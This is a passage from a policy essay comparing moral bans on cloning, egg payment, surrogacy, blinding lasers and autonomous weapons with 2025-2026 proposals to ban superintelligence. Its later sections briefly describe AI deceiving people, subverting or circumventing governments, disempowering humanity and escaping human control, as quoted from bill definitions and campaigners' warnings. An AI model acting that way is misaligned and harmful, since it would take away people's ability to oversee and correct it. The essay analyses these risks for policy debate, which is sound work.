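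Senator Sam Brownback, who led the campaign for a full ban, did not have 60 votes. In June 2002 he considered asking for a two-year moratorium instead, according to Russo's *Cloning steps sideways*. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, offered him a vote on his bill, followed immediately by a vote on a rival bill that would have allowed research cloning. Brownback refused, and the talks collapsed on 12 June. Four weeks later the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium, close to what the left-wing allies wanted, but the Senate had already given up on the subject for the year.

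The split between the allies hurt Brownback, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Patients' groups, universities and biotechnology companies lobbied for research cloning, and some senators who opposed abortion, such as Orrin Hatch, agreed with them. Many feminists never joined the alliance. The columnist Katha Pollitt told National Journal that Norsigian's fears were "nutty". If the allies had all asked for a moratorium from the start, they might have won a few more senators, but they would still have struggled to reach 60 votes.

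They eventually had more success with patents. After the talks failed, Brownback tried to add a ban on patenting cloned embryos to a bill on terrorism insurance. The Senate then voted 65 to 31 to end debate on the bill, and that vote ruled out unrelated amendments, according to NIH's *Cloning*. But in January 2004 Congress barred patents on human organisms through the annual spending law, and in 2011 it made the rule permanent. Conservatives could support the rule because they thought an embryo was a person, and Rifkin's signatories could support it because they did not want companies to own human life. Nobody had to settle what an embryo is, because the rule did not stop any research.

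In 2007 the House voted 213 to 204 against a ban limited to cloning children, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Opponents of all cloning rejected it for the same reason as at the United Nations.

### Paying women for eggs in California

Fear of a market in eggs led to a law in California. In 2004 the state's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, including research cloning, on condition that none of the money was used to pay women for eggs. In 2006 the legislature extended the rule to research that the state did not fund, though women could still be reimbursed for their expenses. Deborah Ortiz, a Democrat who supported stem cell research, wrote the law with George Runner, a conservative Republican, and it passed almost unanimously. The same year a campaign called Hands Off Our Ovaries, whose founders disagreed about abortion, demanded a moratorium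 on all egg collection for research.

The payment ban appealed to people with different aims. Feminists wanted to protect poor women from taking health risks for money. Supporters of stem cell research wanted to show that it could be done responsibly, while opponents expected the ban to reduce it. The opponents were right about the effect. A team at Harvard, which also could not pay, reported in 2011 that hardly any women would donate eggs. Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon, which paid up to $5,000, cloned human embryos two years later. Publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the resulting cells because the women had been paid.

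But California still let fertility patients pay for eggs. A woman could receive about $5,000 for giving eggs to a couple, but only her expenses for giving them to a scientist, even though the hormones and the operation were the same. If payment violates a woman's dignity, it does so in both cases. Fertility doctors cited this inconsistency in arguing that research donors should be paid too, and added that other research volunteers receive money for their time and discomfort. The legislature passed a bill to allow such payments in 2013, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. He wrote that "not everything in life is for sale nor should it be", and that women could hardly give informed consent when nobody knew the long-term risks.

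In 2019 a new governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar bill, ending the ban on payment for research eggs after thirteen years. The rule for state-funded stem cell research remained because it came from the 2004 ballot measure. Supporters of the ban could have removed the inconsistency by extending the ban to fertility clinics, but this would have divided them. Some conservatives opposed egg donation altogether, while many feminists did not want to stop infertile women from using donated eggs.

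### The campaign against surrogacy

The alliance against surrogacy has lasted longer. Stop Surrogacy Now, an international campaign, began in May 2015 with about a hundred signatories. They included Jennifer Lahl, an American nurse who ran a conservative bioethics centre and had helped found Hands Off Our Ovaries, and Kajsa Ekis Ekman, a Swedish feminist on the far left. The campaign called for a complete ban and held that nobody, whether heterosexual, homosexual or single, has a right to a child.

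In March 2023, a hundred lawyers, doctors and other experts from 75 countries issued the Casablanca Declaration. It offers states a draft treaty and asks them to ban surrogacy "whether remunerated or not", as quoted in Catholic News Agency's *International group launches proposal to ban surrogacy worldwide*. BioEdge's *Experts from 75 countries call for the abolition of surrogacy* adds that the signatories reject any system of regulation. One signatory wrote in The Federalist's *Experts combat human rights violations at global anti surrogacy conference* (2024) that participants in the group's Rome conference agreed only on banning surrogacy.

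The campaign gained an important supporter in Reem Alsalem, the UN Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. In *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls*, Alsalem (2025) recommended a treaty against all surrogacy. Until such a treaty exists, she wanted states to punish clients, clinics and agencies but not surrogates, just as Sweden punishes people who buy sex but not those who sell it. Both the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, a feminist group, and ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation that campaigns against abortion, welcomed the report.

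Alsalem appeals to dignity as constraint when she argues that it rules out treating women and children as commodities, and that a surrogate's consent is not enough to justify surrogacy, just as consent cannot justify slavery or the sale of organs. She also argues that many surrogates are poor, know little about the risks or cannot understand their contracts, so their consent is neither free nor informed. This argument about exploitation would not apply to a well-informed woman who carried a child for her sister. Catholic allies are more concerned with the child's origin, and their objection would apply even to her. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, said that every child has a right to an origin "that is fully human", according to ZENIT's *Italy Fights EU on Gestational Surrogacy* (2026).

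Alsalem's evidence is stronger on whether abuses happen than on how common they are. She relied on about 120 voluntary submissions from people and groups, including ADF International, and on consultations with 78 experts. She acknowledged that few reputable published studies were available.

Feminists who favour regulation object to Alsalem's remedy. IPS's *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (2025) cites critics who warn that a blanket ban could harm the women it is meant to protect. In *Full Surrogacy Now* (2019), Sophie Lewis opposes the campaign against surrogacy and calls for surrogates to have the rights and bargaining power of other workers. Cambodia's arrests of pregnant surrogates support these critics. Alsalem can answer that she would not punish surrogates, but her plan would still leave women who want to do this work with only illegal employers,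 who have little reason to treat them well.

Gay and lesbian organisations disagree about surrogacy. Famiglie Arcobaleno, an Italian association of same-sex parents, regards the 2024 law as an attack on gay fathers, who cannot adopt as a couple under Italian law. ArciLesbica, an Italian lesbian organisation, opposes surrogacy as exploitation of women.

In June 2026 Italy and Chile launched a declaration at the Human Rights Council calling for an international moratorium on surrogacy. Cameroon and the Holy See were among its first supporters. ADF International's *Landmark Declaration Calls for International Moratorium on Surrogacy* (2026) calls the moratorium a "stepping stone" to a treaty abolishing the practice. The same day, according to ZENIT, Ireland spoke for 26 of the 27 EU states, with only Italy dissenting, against Alsalem's latest report, which defines motherhood by biology. Ireland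 said that a narrow definition of a mother would reinforce harmful stereotypes. Most of those 26 states prohibit surrogacy themselves, so they were rejecting her reasoning about mothers rather than her conclusion about surrogacy. A treaty that bans surrogacy without giving reasons might win more of their votes than one that includes them.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it, and that a diverse society depends on this. This lets them settle a case without anyone giving up a religion or a philosophy. The political scientist Paul Sabatier was less hopeful about alliances based on such agreement. According to his 1988 theory of advocacy coalitions, lasting alliances need shared beliefs about a whole area of policy, and allies who merely want the same thing for the moment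 soon separate.

Sabatier's theory fits the cloning alliance, which had little influence after 2003, but it fits the surrogacy alliance badly, because that alliance's members have worked together since 2015 while still disagreeing about abortion, religion and markets. A better explanation for its survival is that nobody has yet proposed an exception that would divide them. The cloning alliance was divided from the start over research cloning, which patients' groups wanted to allow. Both wings of the surrogacy alliance reject the obvious exception, unpaid surrogacy. Alsalem says that "expenses" are often payment under another name, and the Catholic Church objects to surrogacy even when no money changes hands.

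A stricter exception might divide the allies. A country might, for example, allow a woman to carry a child for her sister if a judge had questioned her in private, nobody paid her and she could keep the baby if she changed her mind. This would address most of the argument about exploitation but none of the Church's objections. If the feminist signatories still opposed it, they would be objecting to surrogacy itself, not to the conditions in which it usually takes place. The allies may also disagree about punishment. BioEdge's summary of the Casablanca Declaration includes prosecuting participants in surrogacy, who could include the surrogates Alsalem wants to protect.

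Political scientists who study "morality policy", meaning laws on matters such as abortion and gambling, disagree about how much moral principle explains disputes over these laws. Christopher Mooney and others argue that the disputes are unusually hard to settle by compromise because they concern basic values. Gary Mucciaroni found in 2011 that American opponents of gay rights more often argued in public about consequences and procedures than about the morality of homosexuality. Norsigian's testimony was also largely about health risks and missing regulations, though she thought cloning turned reproduction into commerce as well. Arguments like hers can win over people who do not share the moral view, but research may later resolve the concerns they raise. For example, if scientists could grow eggs from skin cells, the danger to egg donors would disappear, and religious conservatives would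 lose an argument that persuades liberals.

Kenneth Meier, another political scientist, argued in the 1990s that when nobody will publicly defend a practice, politicians compete to condemn it and bans pass easily. The British emergency Act of 2001, which covered only the cloning of children, fits this pattern. Congress was an exception, because although hardly anyone there defended cloning a child, the dispute over cloning for research blocked a ban. People from the left and the right have also signed a statement against superintelligence, and they will find it easier to stay united if the law they seek covers only what they all oppose.

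## Weapons banned before they were used

Weapons are harder to ban on moral grounds than cloning, organ sales or surrogacy. Those bans restrain doctors, brokers and patients, and a country that forbids cloning loses little if its neighbour allows it, but a government that gives up a weapon may have to fight an enemy that kept it. In 1995, governments nevertheless banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used one in battle. They have discussed a similar ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 without adopting one.

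### Lasers designed to blind

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The eye's lens concentrates a laser beam on the retina, so even a fairly weak laser can destroy a person's sight. The United States and China were developing lasers that could injure eyes. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state company, advertised a portable one, the ZM-87, for use at two to three kilometres.

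*Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2009) describes how Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) led the push for a ban. They had few allies for a long time. A document in the ICRC's casebook records that a handful of states raised the issue of laser weapons at a United Nations conference between 1978 and 1980, without success. A Swedish and Swiss resolution against blinding failed in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991.

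There were no victims yet, so the Red Cross argued mainly that the weapons were cruel. The law of war has long prohibited weapons that cause more suffering than is needed to put a soldier out of action, and the Red Cross said that lifelong blindness was suffering of this kind. Its publicity showed soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. In a passage that Just Security quotes, it claimed that blinding, unlike other injuries, leaves people in "near total dependence on others".

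Charles Dunlap, a former American military lawyer, attacked this claim in *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published by Just Security. He thought the Red Cross underestimated what blind people can do, and found it strange to forbid a laser that blinds while allowing one that burns its target to death. He was right about blind people, many of whom work and live independently. But if dazzling a soldier for a few minutes is enough to stop him, blinding him for life is needless, however well he copes afterwards. The law still lets an army kill him because killing is sometimes the only way to stop an enemy.

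The Red Cross also appealed to self-interest. It warned that the weapons would cost no more than a rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, experts at the 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead in these lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. Rich countries' armies could therefore conclude that they would be safer if nobody had such weapons. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck explained that the horror of the injuries and the likely spread of the weapons together convinced the Red Cross that it could win enough support.

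### What the protocol forbids

Governments adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other combat functions, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Its articles do not mention dignity.

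The protocol lets states develop and keep blinding lasers, and nobody inspects their arsenals. It allows dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. It also allows lasers for aiming, measuring distance or destroying optical equipment, even if they blind someone by accident, though armies must take precautions against this. The ban protects the naked eye and people wearing glasses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars.

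These gaps helped get the protocol adopted. The United States, which had already invested in the technology, agreed to a ban only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Sweden, the ban's main sponsor, said that no modern army, including its own, would accept a wider ban.

Compliance has been good. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found that no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light since. The protocol came into force in 1998, and the United Nations has listed 109 parties. Weaker lasers have led to disputes. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of shining lasers at its aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship's laser had temporarily blinded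 some of its crew. China denied both accusations.

There is also some evidence that the campaign stopped a weapon that would otherwise have gone into service. In October 1995 the American army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it was about to produce. The army had described the laser as a device for disabling optical sights, which the protocol allows, so the cancellation went further than the protocol required. The ban has held, although it required little of the states that accepted it.

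### Crootof's objection and the reply

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite this success, but Crootof, an American law professor, thinks they are mistaken. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to last if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if armies have not yet adopted it, if the ban's scope is clear and if other states can detect violations.

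Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and dazzlers could often do the same job. Crootof judged that autonomous weapons met only one, pressure from campaigners. They can react faster than any person and go where a soldier could not survive, so no other weapon fully replaces them. She compared them to crossbows and submarines, which governments tried and failed to ban.

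In the memorandum Crootof was answering, Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might. It argued that this made a ban on autonomous weapons "even more pressing". But Crootof pointed out that a greater need for a ban does not make states more willing to accept one.

A better reply is that a weapon's value is easier to judge in hindsight. In 1995 the Red Cross expected mass production of blinding lasers, and two major powers had paid to develop them. If armies had bought them in large numbers, trained soldiers to use them and designed tactics around them, Crootof might have counted them among the weapons that are hard to ban. The ban may be one reason they now look unimportant. This reply is partly convincing, but the United States insisted on keeping its other lasers, which suggests that it gave up only weapons it could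 do without.

### Should a machine decide to kill?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Someone activates it, and it uses sensors to find objects that match a description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

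Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took the dignity argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he reasoned, no improvement in the machine's performance could justify using it. A person deciding whether to kill can understand what death means and may hold back out of mercy, whereas a machine only matches data to a pattern. Although this argument would support a permanent ban, Heyns asked governments for moratoria until they had agreed on international rules.

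One objection is that an artillery shell cannot show mercy either. In both cases a commander decides to attack, and critics of Heyns see the machine as carrying out that decision. His defenders can answer that an artillery crew chooses a particular target, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon may let software choose the victims. But landmines also kill without anyone choosing the victim, so the dignity argument seems to condemn some old weapons too.

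The American roboticist Ronald Arkin raised the harder objection that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who can be frightened, tired or vengeful. A ban would then lead to more civilian deaths. A defender of the ban could cite the German ruling on hijacked aircraft, in which the court refused to count the lives saved by shooting one down. But that ruling protected innocent passengers, whereas the law of war allows armies to kill enemy soldiers. If the killing itself is lawful, the wrong must lie entirely in how a person or machine decided on it. People who care mainly about victims may doubt that preventing this wrong justifies extra deaths.

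According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics of autonomous weapons object mainly that the weapons cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Much of the opposition is therefore about risk.

### Negotiations up to November 2026

An international campaign for a ban began in the spring of 2013, and the parties to the conventional weapons treaty took up the subject that year. They held informal meetings and then set up a group of government experts. *Handle With Care* (2022) notes that the treaty's 2021 review conference could not reach consensus on a ban. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair revised the draft from session to session. In September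 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

Support outside the treaty was even wider. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to produce a draft protocol in 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the committees, proposed 30 days over two years.

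The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

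### Why there is still no ban

Campaigners blame the treaty's consensus rule, which lets any one party block an agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" it. The rule does explain how a few states could stop about a hundred. But the parties also adopted the laser protocol by consensus in 1995, although the United States and China had both been developing the weapons. Unlike in 1995, the powers with the technology were unwilling to give it up in 2026.

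They have more to lose this time, because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is much harder to stop. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in war, though not on a large scale (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A ban adopted in 2028 may therefore come too late to be pre-emptive.

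Autonomous weapons are also harder to define. A broad definition would include some missiles that home in on enemy radar and some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, which militaries have relied on for decades. The Red Cross now proposes to prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Like the 1995 ban, this would let militaries keep weapons they value, in this case those that shoot down missiles. But it would also prohibit autonomous drones that hunt soldiers, and these have no substitute as convenient as dazzlers were for blinding lasers.

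The dignity argument against autonomous weapons also lacks the visible evidence that helped the Red Cross in 1995. A photograph of blinded soldiers shows the cruelty at once. Someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a remotely piloted one, and investigators may be unable to tell which kind of drone was used. This makes it harder to rouse the public and to prove a violation.

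The 163 countries could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind states that refused to join, but it might still make the weapons disreputable. Human Rights Watch believes stigma helped keep even states outside the laser protocol from using blinding lasers. Stigma would need to be much stronger to deter states from using a weapon that helps an army win.

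### Technologies left unbuilt

The contrast between lasers and autonomous weapons is a problem for anyone who cites past bans as precedents. If governments mostly ban things they don't much want, the bans that held are poor evidence of whether governments can ban something valuable. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research was easy to accept partly because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long, and weak demand may help explain why nobody has cloned a human.

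Two collections of abandoned or delayed technologies partly address this problem. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she thinks are valuable but that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. But she includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons only with the caveat that "maybe these just aren't useful", which is the selection problem.

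The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of abandoned military and civilian projects. The American, British and Soviet governments all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Most of the thirty-odd states that considered or began a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failed arms treaties better than weapons nobody built. People may also decide afterwards that an abandoned weapon could never have worked, even though officials had moral or political reasons for giving it up.

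Selection can therefore mislead in both directions. Maas's point is a good reason not to dismiss every abandoned project as worthless, but it doesn't show that moral objections ended these projects. He accepts that cost, infighting and technical doubts explain many of his cases.

The opposite view is that people will eventually build whatever can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version, the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century and engineers had mostly built by 1991. The conjecture is a weak guide to policy because, as this example also shows,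 it sets no deadline. A ban could hold for a century and a half without refuting it.

Blinding lasers partly fit the conjecture, because engineers had built them before the ban. But the conjecture is about ability, while the protocol restricts conduct, and armies have not used these lasers for three decades. A moral objection to using a weapon can succeed even if everyone knows how to make it. Autonomous weapons fit the conjecture better, because states kept developing them throughout the talks. They also fit Sandberg's more modest view that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in strong demand, and work better when few people want it or when it needs large, visible facilities.

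Two cases are too few to establish that a weapon's military value decides whether a ban holds, but other weapons bans also suggest this. The landmine treaty of 1997 banned a cheap and effective weapon, and more than 160 states joined. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they needed mines to defend their borders, and all five had left the treaty by early 2026. The abandoned nuclear programmes are the best evidence against this explanation, since nuclear weapons plainly have military value. But several of those states had an ally's nuclear protection or came under heavy pressure from a superpower.

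The incentive to build a weapon also depends on what people believe about it. Grace argues that if an AI system would probably destroy the people who built it, they have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. But governments would first have to believe that the system was that dangerous. The Red Cross has warned for years that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, yet the states that have them still want to keep them.

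## Proposals to ban superintelligence compared with the earlier bans

Most people who want to ban superintelligence believe it could overpower or kill everyone, so they argue mainly from risk. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom nevertheless proposed permanent bans in September 2026, with prison sentences for anyone who builds superintelligence. The two bills resemble dignity-based bans more in their wording than in their reasons.

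### The 2025 statement and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. This is a moratorium with two conditions, like the one Bernard Lo and his colleagues proposed for cloning in 2010. Dignity appears only in the statement's preamble, in a list of things people fear losing.

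According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Like the opponents of surrogacy, they did not have to agree on their reasons.

The condition about public support leaves room for moral objections. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself could withhold support even after scientists declared it safe. The organisers of the gene-editing summits set a similar requirement in 2015 and dropped it three years later. The statement on superintelligence does not specify how much support would be enough, so this condition could weaken in the same way.

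In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips, stop research leading towards superintelligence and ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI system. By common estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times that amount for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The researchers wanted to prevent only the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and they admitted that governments were not yet willing to adopt the treaty.

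### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

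The summary defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out a way to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

The word "match" sets a much lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already reach it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits that in some cases improved on published ones at least tenfold. The sponsors probably meant something more powerful. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as AI that surpasses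 human intelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. But if the bill uses the summary's wording, a court would start from "match".

The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Officials could therefore act before superintelligence existed. But AI models can already deceive people, so this part of the bill might not be pre-emptive.

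The bill's prospects are poor. Republicans control Congress, and in the week of the bill's launch Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in their Axios column *AI leaders beg* that there were still no new laws by 2 December.

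### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban, drafted it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill's definition covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or circumvent the human authorities. The definition does not mention intelligence, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but could not subvert or circumvent the authorities would be legal.

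ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft, defines those authorities as the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who developed such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction, which matters because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

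The ControlAI draft also bans automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI without a person approving each important stage. The maximum penalty is again life in prison. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving AI skills that could signal the approach of superintelligence, such as hacking and manipulating people.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, the first debate on its principle. That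 debate was due on 13 November, and there is no sign that the bill has advanced. Burnham has, however, called for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI, so he seems to share much of Sobel's aim without supporting a ban.

### If superintelligence were safe

Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and compared it to a rogue power inside British data centres. Sanders's main complaint was that companies are losing control of their own technology. If a developer proved that its superintelligent system would always obey lawful orders, most of this argument would no longer hold. The bills would still apply, because they define superintelligence by its capabilities rather than its likely behaviour.

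Under ControlAI's draft, developers could not defend themselves by saying they meant to produce benefits "of any kind". A developer accused of recklessness also could not rely on precautions that only made a finished superintelligence less dangerous, though a judge could consider them in sentencing. Dignity-based bans characteristically refuse to weigh benefits, but ControlAI refuses because of risk. It thinks that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that no benefit is worth the chance. If that chance became tiny, this reasoning would no longer justify the law's strict wording.

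Sanders also argued that people throughout the world, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine their future. Proof that superintelligence was safe would not meet this objection, but a referendum in favour of it might. His argument is close to dignity as empowerment, which protects people's power to direct their own lives. Dignity as constraint would forbid superintelligence even if voters wanted it, as the French authorities banned dwarf-throwing despite Manuel Wackenheim's consent.

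Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a company trying to build superintelligence, argue that safety is not enough and that human agency should also be preserved. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It warns that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that has the goals its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The proposal is not a permanent ban, because developers could pass each capability threshold once they had proved their safeguards.

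The clearest appeals to dignity came from Pope Leo XIV, in a 2026 encyclical, and from Sanders, in an essay that October. Catholic teaching holds that a person's worth does not depend on ability, a premise the Vatican restated in a January 2025 note on AI. On this view, it is wrong to treat people as inferior because a machine outperforms them. But the premise does not show that building the machine is wrong, because if human worth does not depend on intelligence, a more intelligent machine cannot reduce it.

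Someone who opposes superintelligence on grounds of dignity therefore needs a further argument. The most plausible one is that people who live under a machine's decisions, which they can neither understand nor contest, no longer direct their own lives, however well the machine treats them. Critics can answer that most people already live under markets and bureaucracies they do not understand. But other people run those institutions, and voters can replace at least some of them. This argument is a good reason not to give power to a superintelligence, but a weaker reason not to build one that only answers scientific questions, unless such a system would end up with power anyway, which is a question about risk.

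### Cloning and Warnock as precedents

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, lists human cloning among the technologies that humanity has declined to develop. The example shows that people don't always build whatever they can. But it is weak evidence about whether a ban on superintelligence would hold, because governments can most easily ban technologies that few people want, such as human cloning.

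British peers cited a different precedent, the fourteen-day rule for embryo research. Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate of 29 January 2026 on an international moratorium, in which Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, repeated a point Baroness Harding had made a few days earlier. Harding had said that Mary Warnock proposed the rule when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so Warnock had thought through the moral question before the technology was available. Harding added that settled rules had given British embryo research a competitive advantage. Hunt thought Britain could gain in the same way by leading on superintelligence.

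Warnock's example supports making rules early more strongly than it supports a moratorium. Her committee let research continue up to a limit that nobody could reach for decades. A moratorium on superintelligence would restrict companies immediately, because they are already working towards it. Hunt asked the government to consider both a moratorium and an international agreement, with the risk-based aim of letting development proceed only in a safe and controllable way.

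Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, replied that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had reached this view after talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, but did not give his reasons in his four-minute speech. He supported Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, so he too was willing to consider the moral questions early. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president.

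The Bishop of Hereford came closest to an argument from dignity. He said that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and he wanted a moratorium until developers could build these virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. Developers might one day claim to have met even these conditions, and governments would then have to decide whether a machine was wise and loving.

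### Comparing the features

Superintelligence differs from a cloned child and a sold kidney in most of the ways that affected how well the earlier bans held.

| | Cloning a child | Selling a kidney | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden act** | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb | Paying for an organ | Reaching a level of ability that each bill defines differently |
| **Visibility** | A genetic test can identify a clone | Doctors can tell that a patient has had a transplant | Data centres are easy to see, but a model's abilities are not |
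| **Who profits** | Few known customers or providers | Patients and brokers | Very large companies, their investors and possibly armies |
| **Moving abroad** | Easy for a small clinic | Easy for patients who can pay | Slow for data centres, quick for a finished model |
| **Effect of one breach** | The ban can continue | The ban can continue | Possibly irreversible |
| **Permitted substitute** | Donated eggs or sperm | Donation and kidney exchange | Less capable or more specialised AI |

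Placing a cloned embryo in a womb is a distinct act, whereas AI improves gradually and unevenly. Tarassenko described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, on which AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, was already superhuman at its one task while general-purpose AI was still at the lowest level. He expected the next generation of models to move up. Experts may disagree about when a model has reached a given level, so a developer could keep claiming that its model is still below it.

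The limit on calculations in the draft treaty avoids this problem, because inspectors could count calculations much as embryologists count days. But it would go out of date faster than the fourteen-day rule, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The treaty's drafters acknowledged that new methods could weaken the limit.

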